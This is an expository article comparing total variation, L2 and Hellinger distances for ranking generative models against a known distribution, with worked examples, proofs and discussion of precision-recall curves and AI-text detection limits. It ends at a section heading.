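# Total variation, L2 and Hellinger distance for ranking generative models against a known distribution

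## The ranking task and the three distances

Total variation, L2 and Hellinger distance each measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Each is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They can be used to rank generative models (programs that produce text, images or records by random sampling) when the distribution the models should reproduce is known. *Evaluation of Categorical Generative Models* (Regol, Kroon and Coates, 2022) defines the task as using samples from two unknown distributions to decide which is closer to a given reference distribution. The answer can depend on which distance is used, because the three weight the same errors differently.

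### A generative model as a distribution

A generative model may give different outputs for the same input. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and draws the next token from those probabilities (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. If a model gives probability 0.6 to "Heads" as its first token and then 0.9 to stopping, the reply "Heads" has probability 0.54. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats a language model as one probability distribution over texts for each prompt and each choice of decoding settings, such as the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token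 probabilities.

Comparing a model with a known distribution requires a finite set of outcomes, but many different texts can express the same outcome. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which tests whether language models can draw from a distribution described in the prompt, uses a parser to extract the outcome from each reply. The model's probability of an outcome is then the total probability of all replies that the parser maps to it. The parser maps replies with no valid outcome, such as a number outside the distribution's support, to one extra symbol whose reference probability is zero. Without this symbol, a model could give invalid replies half the time and still score perfectly, because only its valid replies would count.

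After this step, the model and the reference are each a list of n numbers that sum to one. For a die, n is 6, or 7 with the extra symbol. The reference gives outcome x probability p(x), and the model gives it q(x). None of the three distances depends on how similar the outcomes are, so a model that shifts probability from face 1 to face 2 gets the same score as one that shifts it from face 1 to face 6. Treating the second mistake as worse requires a different kind of measure, such as the Wasserstein distance, which increases with how far the probability has to move.

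### Where a known reference comes from

For most real data, p is unknown. No one can write down the probability of every possible photograph, for example, so evaluators use held-out examples instead. But p is available in several situations, which are more common than one might expect.

Researchers can construct the known distribution themselves. Regol and colleagues built one over 6⁶ = 46,656 outcomes, with only a few distinct probability values and zero for most outcomes, and trained three generative models on 10,000 draws from it. They argue that a model can score well on the usual measure, the likelihood it gives to unseen data, and still generate poor samples, whereas a known p lets one check the probability of each outcome directly. Because critics call synthetic tests too simple to be representative, they made the benchmark large and mostly empty, like the space of protein sequences.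 *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening* (Regol and Coates, 2024) extends this approach.

The reference may also be a distribution stated in words, such as a fair die, a coin with a given bias, or the answer shares of a survey. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model put probability 0.678 on heads. It could usually describe such distributions correctly but could not sample from them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same gap. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests how well 11 models sample from 15 named distributions. One of its motivating cases is a model that writes multiple-choice questions. The model should spread the correct answer evenly over the positions, so the reference is the uniform distribution on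 the answer letters.

A formula can also supply p. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (2024) trains an image model on coloured handwritten digits and compares the colour frequencies in its samples with probabilities derived analytically from the rules that generated the data. When the formula would be too long to write, p can come from an exact simulator, a program in which every random step has a stated probability.

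Finally, the reference may be another model. A company may advertise one language model behind its service and quietly run a cheaper one. An auditor with a copy of the advertised model can use that copy as p. Here p need not be accurate, because the auditor is only checking whether the service runs the advertised model.

### Probability access and sample access

Computing a distance requires p(x) and q(x). With *probability access*, one can look up the exact probability of any outcome. With *sample access*, one can only draw outcomes and count them. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies both, along with their combination, called dual access. *Distribution Testing Meets Sum Estimation* (2025) gives the same definitions and credits probability access to Rubinfeld and Servedio. With sample access alone, testing whether a distribution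 lies within one total variation tolerance of a reference or beyond a larger one requires a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to n (as n/log n). Canonne and Rubinfeld show that with dual access, the number of queries depends on the gap between the two tolerances but not on n.

Access to the reference distribution is usually easy. A fair die or a constructed benchmark provides both samples and exact probabilities, and *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) points to richer representations, including certain probabilistic circuits, that also provide both.

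Access to the model's probabilities varies a good deal. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read all of them, and some services will also score a text that the user submits, token by token (*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), commercial services typically return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for only the 20 most probable next tokens. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports log-probabilities for the first token of a reply from two GPT-4o models, but other services tested rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

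The effect of a cap of 20 depends on the outcome space. In *Auditing the Judge* the outcomes were two verdicts, yes and no, and both fell outside the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. The cap is nearly as safe for a die. With a thousand possible outcomes, it removes the rare ones, and an evaluator who sets their probabilities to zero will report that the model never produces them. The parser is a second obstacle, because getting an outcome's probability from token probabilities requires summing over every reply that states the outcome. Even though they ran the model themselves, Arabi and colleagues usually could not compute that sum, so they estimated q from samples.

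Theorists have most often studied the case where p is fully known and q is only sampled. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) calls this identity testing, and uses the term equivalence testing when both distributions are only sampled. An audit in *Betting against the simulator* (2026) is an example of equivalence testing. The auditor sends a prompt to the service, generates eight replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the advertised model, and compares the replies from the two sources. The local copy could in principle give probabilities, but the audit still counts as equivalence testing because the method doesn't use them.

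### The three distances, worked on one die

The definitions are short. Sums run over all n outcomes.

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

L2(p, q) = √( Σ (p(x) − q(x))² )

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² ) = √( 1 − Σ √(p(x)·q(x)) )

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute gaps between p and q over all outcomes. Both distributions sum to one, so a model's total excess on some outcomes equals its total shortfall on others. The plain sum therefore counts all misplaced probability twice, and the ½ corrects for that. TV runs from 0 to 1. It also equals the largest gap between p and q on any event, meaning any set of outcomes (Daskalakis, Xia and colleagues, *Hypothesis Testing* lecture notes, 2018). The set of all outcomes that the model over-produces has this largest gap, because its gap is the total excess, which is TV, and adding or removing outcomes cannot increase it.

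L2 is the straight-line distance between the two lists, treated as points in n-dimensional space. Its largest value is √2, reached when p puts all its probability on one outcome and q puts all of its on another.

Hellinger distance (H) is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two lists of probabilities, divided by √2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The second form of the definition comes from expanding each squared difference into p(x) + q(x) − 2√(p(x)·q(x)) and using the fact that p and q each sum to 1. H equals 1 exactly when the model and the reference have no possible outcome in common. Taking square roots enlarges differences between probabilities near zero, so a step from 0 to 0.01 changes the root by 0.1, while a step from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by 0.007.

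Suppose the reference is a fair die and the model is a loaded die that shows a six half the time and each of the other faces a tenth of the time.

| Face | Fair die, p | Loaded die, q | Absolute difference | Squared difference | Squared difference of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, each | 0.1667 | 0.1000 | 0.0667 | 0.0044 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.1667 | 0.5000 | 0.3333 | 0.1111 | 0.0893 |
| Sum over six faces | 1 | 1 | 0.6667 | 0.1333 | 0.1317 |

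Half of 0.6667 gives TV = 0.333. The square root of 0.1333 gives L2 = 0.365. Half of 0.1317 is 0.0658, and its square root gives H = 0.257. The TV value means that the probability of a six is 0.333 higher under the loaded die, and that no other event has a larger difference in probability. The three distances are on different scales, so H being the smallest is not meaningful, but the six's share of each sum can be compared. The six contributes half of the sum for TV, 68 per cent of the sum for Hellinger and 83 per cent of the sum for L2.

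The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is more familiar in machine learning than any of these three distances. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over outcomes drawn from the reference, and training a language model to give its training text high probability amounts to reducing it. For the loaded die it is 0.243 with natural logarithms, and 0.294 if p and q change places, so it is not symmetric. KL is a problem for ranking because a single outcome with p(x) > 0 and q(x) = 0 makes the sum infinite. A die that never shows a one but is otherwise even and a die that always shows a six both have infinite KL against the fair die, although their TVs are 0.167 and 0.833. *Measuring Distribution Distances* (Fuge, 2025) presents a bounded alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q each with their average and never exceeds log 2. TV and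 Hellinger distance also stay finite. TV, H² and KL are all f-divergences, measures that average some convex function of the ratio p(x)/q(x). L2 depends only on the difference between p(x) and q(x) and is not an f-divergence, so it can increase when outcomes are merged into fewer groups.

### Conventions that change the number

The same two dice can yield quite different published figures, depending on a factor of two or a square root.

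| What an author may report | Loaded die against fair die |
|---|---|
| TV, with the ½ | 0.333 |
| TV, without the ½ | 0.667 |
| L2 | 0.365 |
| L2 squared | 0.133 |
| H, with the ½ | 0.257 |
| H squared, with the ½ | 0.066 |
| H, without the ½ | 0.363 |
| H squared, without the ½ | 0.132 |

All of these are in use. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, omit the ½ from Hellinger distance, so theirs runs from 0 to √2. They note that Le Cam includes the factor, that others use the name for the squared distance, and that Tierney doubles TV. Squared L2 also appears as a special case of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which Arabi and colleagues train their model to reduce. Maximum mean discrepancy is a general-purpose distance that depends on a chosen similarity function, and when that function counts only exact matches, its square is the sum of squared differences.

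Errors in these definitions are common enough that a reader should check the formula before comparing figures. Regol and colleagues write the sum of squared differences, with no root, and label it "ℓ² or Hellinger distance", though these are different distances. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright define TV with the ½ but in the same line set it equal to the full sum of absolute differences. They also give L2 a maximum of 1 instead of √2. The 2018 lecture notes make a more harmful error. They define H as the squared Hellinger distance without the ½, then quote the inequality TV ≤ √2·H, which holds for the unsquared distance with the ½. For the loaded die, the formula as printed gives an upper bound of 0.186 on TV, when the true value is 0.333.

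A score labelled as TV distance can also be one where higher is better. *Probabilistic causal graphs as categorical data synthesizers* (2025) compares several generators of synthetic records and reports a "TVD" of 0.9979 for the best and 97.6 for the runner-up. These values make sense only as one minus TV, the second as a percentage, so a reader who took the label literally would pick the worst model.

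Doubling or squaring every model's distance to a single reference leaves the ranking unchanged. Squaring can change the ranking when distances are averaged over several references. Suppose model 1 has L2 distances of 0.10 and 0.50 on two prompts, and model 2 has 0.32 on both. Model 1 has the lower mean distance, 0.30 against 0.32, but model 2 has the lower mean squared distance, 0.102 against 0.130. An evaluation over many prompts therefore has to state whether it squared before averaging.

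Arabi and colleagues write q for the target distribution, as do Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright. TV, L2 and H are symmetric, so swapping the letters doesn't affect them, but copying a KL divergence with its letters swapped can change its value.

### Inequalities between the distances

The three distances constrain one another, and the proofs take a few lines each.

Total variation and Hellinger distance satisfy H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H. The lower bound holds because |√p − √q| ≤ √p + √q for any non-negative p and q. Multiplying both sides by |√p − √q| gives (√p − √q)² ≤ |p − q|, and summing over outcomes and halving gives H² ≤ TV. The upper bound comes from writing |p − q| as |√p − √q|·(√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the root sums of squares. The squares of the first factor sum to 2H², and those of the second sum to 2 + 2Σ√(pq) = 4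 − 2H². Taking half the product of the roots gives TV ≤ H·√(2 − H²), which is at most √2·H. If TV is defined without the ½, both bounds double; *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) uses this definition and has 2H² ≤ TV ≤ √8·H.

L2 is at most √2·TV. The model over-produces some outcomes and under-produces others, and the absolute differences in probability sum to TV within each group. A sum of squares of non-negative numbers never exceeds the square of their sum, so each group contributes at most TV² to L2², which is therefore at most 2·TV². Equality holds when the model moves probability from one outcome to another. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright state the looser bound L2 ≤ 2·TV, which is enough for their purposes.

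TV ≤ (√n/2)·L2. This follows from Cauchy–Schwarz with every gap |p(x) − q(x)| multiplied by 1, which shows that the sum of the n gaps is at most √n times the root of the sum of their squares. Equality holds when all n gaps have the same size.

For the loaded die the chains read 0.066 ≤ 0.333 ≤ 0.363, then 0.365 ≤ 0.471, then 0.333 ≤ 0.447.

A small TV thus guarantees a small L2, whatever the size of the outcome space, and a TV of 0.01 limits L2 to 0.014. A small H guarantees that both TV and L2 are small, since L2 ≤ √2·TV ≤ 2H. TV limits H less tightly. The bound is H ≤ √TV, so a model with a TV of 0.01 may still have an H of 0.1.

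The constant in the bounds on TV and H in terms of L2 contains √n, so these bounds become uninformative for large n. An L2 of 0.01 implies a TV of at most 0.012 on a die. On 10,000 outcomes the bound is 0.5, and from 40,000 outcomes on it is useless, because TV cannot exceed 1. In the worst case, the reference spreads its probability evenly over one half of the outcomes and the model spreads its probability evenly over the other half, so the model never produces anything that the reference allows. With 46,656 outcomes, the size of the space that Regol and colleagues used, TV and H are then both 1, the maximum, while L2 is only 0.0093. An L2 value reported without n is therefore nearly uninterpretable as a measure of quality. L2 may still rank models, but at this size it ranks them by something other than how much probability they have misplaced.

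The inequalities guarantee that a ranking under one distance holds under another only when the models' scores are very far apart. For a lower TV to guarantee a lower H, the better model's √TV has to be below the worse model's TV/√2. If the worse model has a TV of 0.06, the better one needs a TV under 0.0018, about thirty times smaller. Candidates worth comparing are usually much closer than that. With a reference distribution of ten common outcomes and a thousand rare ones, three models can each rank first under a different distance.

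## How each distance weighs different errors

The reference in that example has ten common outcomes with probability 0.05 each and 1,000 rare outcomes with probability 0.0005 each, so each group has a total probability of 0.5. The models differ from the reference as follows.

| Model | Error | TV | L2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five common outcomes are 0.006 too high and five are 0.006 too low | 0.030 | 0.0190 | 0.030 |
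| B | 500 rare outcomes are 0.00012 too high and 500 are 0.00012 too low | 0.060 | 0.0038 | 0.061 |
| C | 40 rare outcomes never appear, and all others are too high by a factor of 1/0.98 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 0.100 |

TV ranks model C closest and B farthest, L2 ranks B closest and A farthest, and Hellinger distance ranks A closest and C farthest. These figures use exact probabilities, so the disagreement is not due to sampling noise.

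### What a single outcome adds

TV, L2² and H² are all sums over outcomes. An outcome with reference probability p and model probability q = p + δ adds |δ|/2 to TV, δ² to L2² and ½(√(p + δ) − √p)² to H². When δ is small compared with p, √(p + δ) − √p is about δ/(2√p), so the outcome adds about δ²/(8p) to H².

The approximation is accurate to within about 14 per cent when δ is 24 per cent of p, as in Model B. It fails for large errors. If the model never produces the outcome, δ = −p and the formula gives p/8, but the true contribution is p/2. If the model invents an outcome, p = 0 and the formula is undefined, but the true contribution is δ/2.

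The contributions are easier to compare in terms of the relative error r = δ/p. The outcome then adds p|r|/2 to TV, p²r² to L2² and about p·r²/8 to H². TV and H² both weight an error by the outcome's probability, while L2² weights it by the square of the probability, which makes rare outcomes almost vanish. H² differs from TV in using the square of the relative error. There is also an exact relation between the two:

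½(√q − √p)² = ½|q − p| · |√q − √p| / (√q + √p)

Multiplying an outcome's contribution to TV by the last fraction gives its contribution to H². For a small relative error r, the fraction is about |r|/4, so a 12 per cent error contributes about 3 per cent as much to H² as it does to TV. The fraction is 1 when either p or q is zero, so H² counts missing and invented outcomes in full and gives all other errors less weight than TV does.

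L2 is related to Hellinger distance in a similar way. Since p − q = (√p − √q)(√p + √q),

L2² = Σ (√p − √q)² · (√p + √q)²

Each squared error factors as (p − q)² = (√p − √q)²(√p + √q)². The first factor is the term in the Hellinger sum. The second is a weight of roughly 4p when q is near p, which is 0.2 for a common outcome in the example and 0.002 for a rare one. For an outcome the model never produces, the weight is only p. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) divides (p − q)² by this weight to bound H² by L2² when both distributions give every outcome probability at least c. With the ½ in H², the bound is L2²/(8c). It limits Model B's H to 0.069, close to the true 0.061, but it limits Model A's only to 0.30, ten times the true value. It doesn't cover Model C, which gives 40 outcomes probability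 zero.

### Why each model wins once

The next table splits each distance by the group of outcomes that causes it. The last three columns are in millionths.

| Model and outcomes | Number | Relative error | Adds to TV | Adds to L2² | Adds to H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common | 10 | ±12% | 30,000 | 360 | 904 |
| B, rare | 1,000 | ±24% | 60,000 | 14.4 | 3,667 |
| C, missing | 40 | −100% | 10,000 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
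| C, common | 10 | +2% | 5,102 | 10.4 | 26 |
| C, other rare | 960 | +2% | 4,898 | 0.1 | 25 |

TV measures only the total probability in the wrong place, which is 2 per cent for C, 3 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B. It doesn't depend on how that total is divided among individual errors.

L2 depends heavily on how large the individual errors are. Each error in A is 50 times as large as each error in B, so its square is 2,500 times as large. B has 100 times as many errors, so A's L2² is 25 times B's and its L2 is five times B's. B therefore ranks better under L2, even though it misplaces twice as much probability as A.

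A and B both have errors on half of the probability, but B's relative errors are twice as large, so its Hellinger distance H is also twice as large. C's missing outcomes hold 2 per cent of the probability but account for more than 99 per cent of its H², because Hellinger distance gives little weight to small relative errors and a missing outcome has a relative error of 100 per cent.

The L2 ranking of B and C depends on where C puts the 2 per cent of probability it loses. C spreads it over all the other outcomes in proportion to their probability, which makes each of the ten common outcomes 0.001 too high and accounts for half of C's L2². If C gave it only to the other rare outcomes, its L2 would be 0.0032, below B's 0.0038, and C would rank ahead of B. Its TV would still be 0.020 and its H about 0.100.

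### Missing and invented probability

Model C's error is common because many systems deliberately cut off unlikely outcomes and rescale the rest. The truncated model under-produces the removed outcomes and over-produces all the others, so its total shortfall, which is the TV from the full distribution, equals the probability removed. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves this for attention weights, the probabilities a language model uses to weigh earlier parts of a text, and *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators* (2025) proves it for a generative model that discards its low-probability region.

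If the removed probability is ε, the surviving outcomes have q = p/(1 − ε). TV is then ε, and since Σ√(pq) = √(1 − ε), H² = 1 − √(1 − ε), or about ε/2. Neither distance depends on how many outcomes are missing or how rare each one is, and no model that misses probability ε can have a lower TV or H. H is largest when the lost probability goes to outcomes that have zero probability under the reference. TV is still ε, but H² roughly doubles to ε, the most that the bound H² ≤ TV allows, because the missing and invented outcomes each contribute ε/2. With ε = 0.02, H rises from 0.100 to 0.141.

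L2 depends on how the missing probability is split up. If the model drops a single outcome of probability 0.02, L2 is at least 0.02. If the same total is split across 40 dropped outcomes of probability 0.0005, they contribute only 0.0032 to L2 on their own, and 20,000 outcomes of one millionth contribute 0.00014.

The distances penalize inventing outcomes as much as missing them. Suppose a model gives invalid replies 4 per cent of the time and otherwise matches the running reference in proportion. Its TV is 0.04 and its H is 0.142, whatever the invalid replies are. If they are all the same string, L2 is 0.0405. If they are spread evenly over a million different strings, L2 is 0.0064, nearly all of it because the probabilities of the common outcomes are 4 per cent too low. That is about a third of Model A's L2, although one in 25 of this model's replies is impossible under the reference.

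If a parser maps all invalid replies to a single symbol, as Arabi and colleagues' does, L2 is 0.0405 no matter how varied those replies are. Treating each distinct invalid string as a separate outcome changes L2 but not TV or H.

### Errors spread over many outcomes

Small errors on many outcomes affect the three distances in the same way as probability spread thinly over invented outcomes. Take a uniform reference on n outcomes and a model that is 24 per cent too high on half of them and 24 per cent too low on the other half. TV is 0.12 and H is 0.086 for every even n. L2 is 0.24/√n, so it falls from 0.098 for a die to 0.0076 for a thousand outcomes and 0.00024 for a million, even though the relative errors are the same in all three cases.

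Waggoner (2014), in *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions*, places L2 in a family of distances that raise each gap to some power, add the results and take the matching root. With power 1, each gap counts in proportion to its size, and the distance is twice TV. As the power grows, the largest gaps dominate, and in the limit the distance equals the single largest gap. This is 0.006 for Model A, 0.00012 for B and 0.00102 for C, which ranks the models in the same order as L2.

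Waggoner also gives a general bound for thinly spread distributions. If neither distribution gives any outcome a probability above ε², their L2 distance is at most 2ε, even if they have no outcome in common. For example, any two distributions in which every outcome has probability 0.0001 or less are within 0.02 of each other in L2. Waggoner describes the consequence as an apparent size for the outcome space. At tolerance ε, a thinly spread distribution can be treated almost as if it were uniform on 1/ε² outcomes, however many it really has.

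### The claim that Hellinger distance is more sensitive to the tail

For errors of the same relative size on the same total probability, neither TV nor Hellinger distance depends on whether the outcomes are common or rare. Moving Model A's 12 per cent errors from the common outcomes to the rare ones, half up and half down, leaves both distances exactly unchanged, at 0.030 each, while L2 falls from 0.0190 to 0.0019. Both are therefore more sensitive to the tail than L2, but for errors like these, tail sensitivity is not a reason to prefer Hellinger distance to TV, although people often recommend it on that ground.

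A small error δ on an outcome with true probability p adds about δ²/(8p) to H², so the same error counts for more on a rare outcome than on a common one. In the example, adding 0.0001 to a rare outcome adds about 90 times as much to H² as adding 0.0001 to a common one, while the two changes add the same amount to TV. But H² never gives an error more weight than TV does, and even the change to the rare outcome adds less than 5 per cent as much to H² as to TV.

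The square root also makes H look more sensitive than it is. *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025) points out that TV is proportional to the mass involved and Hellinger distance to its square root. If the missing probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, TV falls a hundredfold to 0.0002, but H falls only tenfold, from 0.100 to 0.010. A reader comparing 0.010 with 0.0002 may think that H picks up an error that TV does not. But when missing probability is the models' only fault, both distances depend only on how much is missing, so they always rank the models in the same order.

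Hellinger distance treats large relative errors as much worse than small ones, as do other f-divergences to different degrees. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon et al., 2020) shows that every f-divergence with a smooth enough defining function agrees with KL, up to a constant factor, when p and q are close. Squared Hellinger distance is then about a quarter of KL. This does not apply to TV because its defining function has a kink where p = q, so TV grows in proportion to small errors rather than to their squares.

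The smooth divergences differ on large errors. Shannon and colleagues classify them by *tail weights*, a pair of numbers for how fast the penalty grows when the model's probability is far too high and when it is far too low. KL has weights (1, 2) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence has (1, 1). *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives squared Hellinger distance (3/2, 3/2), so it treats the two directions alike and lies between KL and KL with its arguments swapped. A divergence is bounded only if both weights are below 2. When these measures are rescaled to agree on small errors, missing an outcome of probability p adds 1.39p to Jensen–Shannon and 2p to squared Hellinger distance, and makes KL infinite. "Tail" here refers to extreme ratios of the true probability p to the model's probability q, not directly to rare outcomes. Missing outcomes are usually rare, so the two meanings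 often coincide in practice, which is probably why people confuse them.

### Telling missing outcomes from invented ones

Because TV, L2 and H are symmetric, none of them can distinguish a model that misses outcomes from one that invents them. Suppose a model reverses Model C's error by spreading 2 per cent of its probability evenly over 40 outcomes that the reference rules out, while keeping all other outcomes in the correct proportions. Its TV is 0.020, its L2 is 0.0045 and its H is 0.100, the same as Model C's to the precision given. Inventing outcomes could be much worse than missing some for a model that writes dosage instructions, while the reverse could be true for one that generates test cases.

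A single score cannot show which kind of error a model makes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this for image models with CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures in ten classes. It compares a reference set of five classes with sets containing the first one, two, and so on up to all ten classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual image score, was similar for the set with four classes, which lacks one, and the set with six, which has one too many. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) distinguishes a third failure, mode shrinkage, in which a model produces the right kinds of output but makes those of each kind too much alike. On a finite outcome space, the model then gives too much probability to some outcomes in a group and too little to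 the rest, and a single number cannot identify this failure either.

Precision and recall distinguish missing outcomes from invented ones. *Precision* is the probability that an outcome drawn from the model is possible under the reference. *Recall* is the probability that an outcome drawn from the reference is possible under the model. Model C has precision 1 and recall 0.98, and its mirror image has precision 0.98 and recall 1.

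Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use similar quantities to show why language models make both kinds of error. A cutoff rule keeps only the most probable next tokens, which would work perfectly if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. In their tests of 14 language models, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. For one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, they moved the cutoff from the first token to rank 80,000, using another model to judge which tokens could lead to a valid text. Precision dropped sharply at first, while recall rose only slowly. A tight cutoff thus makes a model more like C, and a loose one more like the mirror image. The paper also proves that if each step loses a fixed share of valid continuations, the share of valid texts the model can still produce shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

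Precision and recall in this form depend only on which probabilities are zero. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) calls them "entirely insensitive to mass discrepancies", and Models A and B both score a perfect 1 on each. They can also change noticeably when the model barely changes. If Model C gave each of its 40 missing outcomes a probability of one in a billion, its recall would jump from 0.98 to 1.

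Sajjadi and colleagues avoid this by replacing the two numbers with a curve. A model has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ makes up a share β of the reference and a share α of the model's output. Choosing μ differently gives different pairs, and the best pairs form the curve. To compute it, one picks a positive number λ and takes

α(λ) = Σ min(λ·p(x), q(x)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

For large λ, α(λ) becomes the precision defined above, and for small λ, β(λ) becomes the recall. At λ = 1 both equal Σ min(p, q) = 1 − TV, so TV corresponds to the point on the curve where precision and recall are equal.

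| Model | Recall at λ = ½ | Precision and recall at λ = 1 | Precision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Mirror of C | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The outer columns separate C from its mirror image, and they show that neither A nor B makes any outcome's probability too low or too high by a factor of two. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue for reporting the whole curve because the two extreme values can both be 1 for quite different distributions that allow the same outcomes, and the differences show only between those extremes.

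Hellinger distance uses the whole curve. *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines D(λ) = min(1, λ) − α(λ), the amount by which precision falls short of its best possible value at λ, and proves that every f-divergence is a weighted sum of D(λ) over λ. For H² the weight works out to 1/(4λ^1.5), while TV is D(1). The proof assumes that p and q allow the same outcomes, but integrating over λ from 0 to infinity also gives the correct H² for Model C and its mirror image.

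For Model A, D(λ) is a narrow triangle that rises from zero at λ = 0.88 to 0.03 at λ = 1 and returns to zero at λ = 1.12. TV is the height of the triangle, 0.03, and H² is a quarter of its area, 0.0009. For Model C, D(λ) is 0.02λ from 0 to 1, so it is lower at λ = 1 but spread over a much wider range of λ, and H² is 0.01. The mirror image of Model C has the same total, but it comes almost entirely from λ above 1. Adding up over all λ therefore loses the distinction between missing and invented outcomes. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives an equivalent result in terms of guessing. Someone sees one output and must say whether it came from the reference or the model, knowing in advance how likely each source is. TV depends only on the case where the sources are equally likely, while Hellinger distance averages over all starting odds, with extra weight on lopsided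 ones. At lopsided odds, only an outcome with an extreme ratio of p to q can change the guess, so small relative errors add nothing.

An evaluator who wants to keep TV can split it instead. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) divides the sum of absolute differences into three parts: missing probability, on outcomes that the reference allows and the model has cut off; invented probability, on outcomes that the model allows and the reference does not; and differences on outcomes that both allow. For Model C the parts are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, which add up to twice its TV. For the mirror image they are 0, 0.02 and 0.02. For A and B the whole sum, 0.06 and 0.12 respectively, falls in the last part, which shows that neither model misses or invents any outcomes.

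## What a small distance guarantees

Which of models A, B and C is best depends on how people will use the output as well as on p and q, because a small TV, a small Hellinger distance and a small L2 distance rule out different problems.

### Events and scores

A small TV limits the model's error on every yes-or-no question about the output, because TV is the largest gap in probability on any event. It also limits the error in averages. Let f be a score that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, such as a grade. The average score under the reference minus the average under the model is Σ (p(x) − q(x))·f(x). This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals TV. By symmetry, the two averages never differ by more than TV in either direction. If a grading scheme gives outputs from the reference an average of 0.90, it gives outputs from Model A, whose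 TV is 0.030, an average between 0.87 and 0.93. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares servers that run the same language model on different software, and gives this limit on any evaluation metric as one reason for choosing TV.

The limit grows with the range of the score. If a bad output can cost up to $1,000, a TV of 0.03 allows the average cost to be $30 too high. TV does not limit the error in the average when the cost is unbounded. The limit is also a worst case, which Model A reaches only on a score that rewards the five outcomes it over-produces and not the five it under-produces, or the reverse. If only one known score matters, it is better to compare its averages directly. TV is useful when there are many scores, or when the relevant score is not yet clear.

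### Telling the model from the reference on one draw

As in the earlier guessing problem, suppose a judge who knows both distributions sees one outcome and guesses which distribution produced it. If the two sources are equally likely, the judge does best by naming the distribution that gives the outcome the higher probability, and is right with probability ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)). Because Σ max(p(x), q(x)) and Σ min(p(x), q(x)) add up to 2, and Σ min(p(x), q(x)) is 1 − TV, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV). With the loaded die from earlier, the judge answers "loaded" after a six and "fair" after anything else, and is right two times in three. For models A, B and C, the best accuracy is 51.5, 53 and 51 per cent.

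Research on detecting AI-written text uses the same formula. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) treats human and AI writing as two distributions over all possible texts and shows that no detector can have an error rate below ½(1 − TV) when both sources are equally likely. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, meaning that no text could come from both. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), on AI-generated images, gives two related limits. The share of AI items that a detector catches exceeds the share of human items it wrongly flags by at most TV. The area under the detector's ROC curve, which is the probability that it scores a random AI item above a random human one, is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. If TV were 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts could catch at most 11 per cent of AI texts, and its area under the curve would be at most 0.595.

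These limits are exact, but nobody knows the two distributions needed to compute them for text. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language do not share one distribution, and that each AI model's distribution changes with its version, prompt and settings. Experiments on detectors therefore give very different results. In one that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. In another, detectors built for a standardised graduate admissions essay separated human from AI writing almost perfectly. Ranking models against a known p avoids this problem.

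The formula also assumes that a sample is equally likely to come from either source. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of essays are AI-written, only about 16 per cent of the essays it flags are AI-written.

### Coupling, and why language models run faster with a good draft

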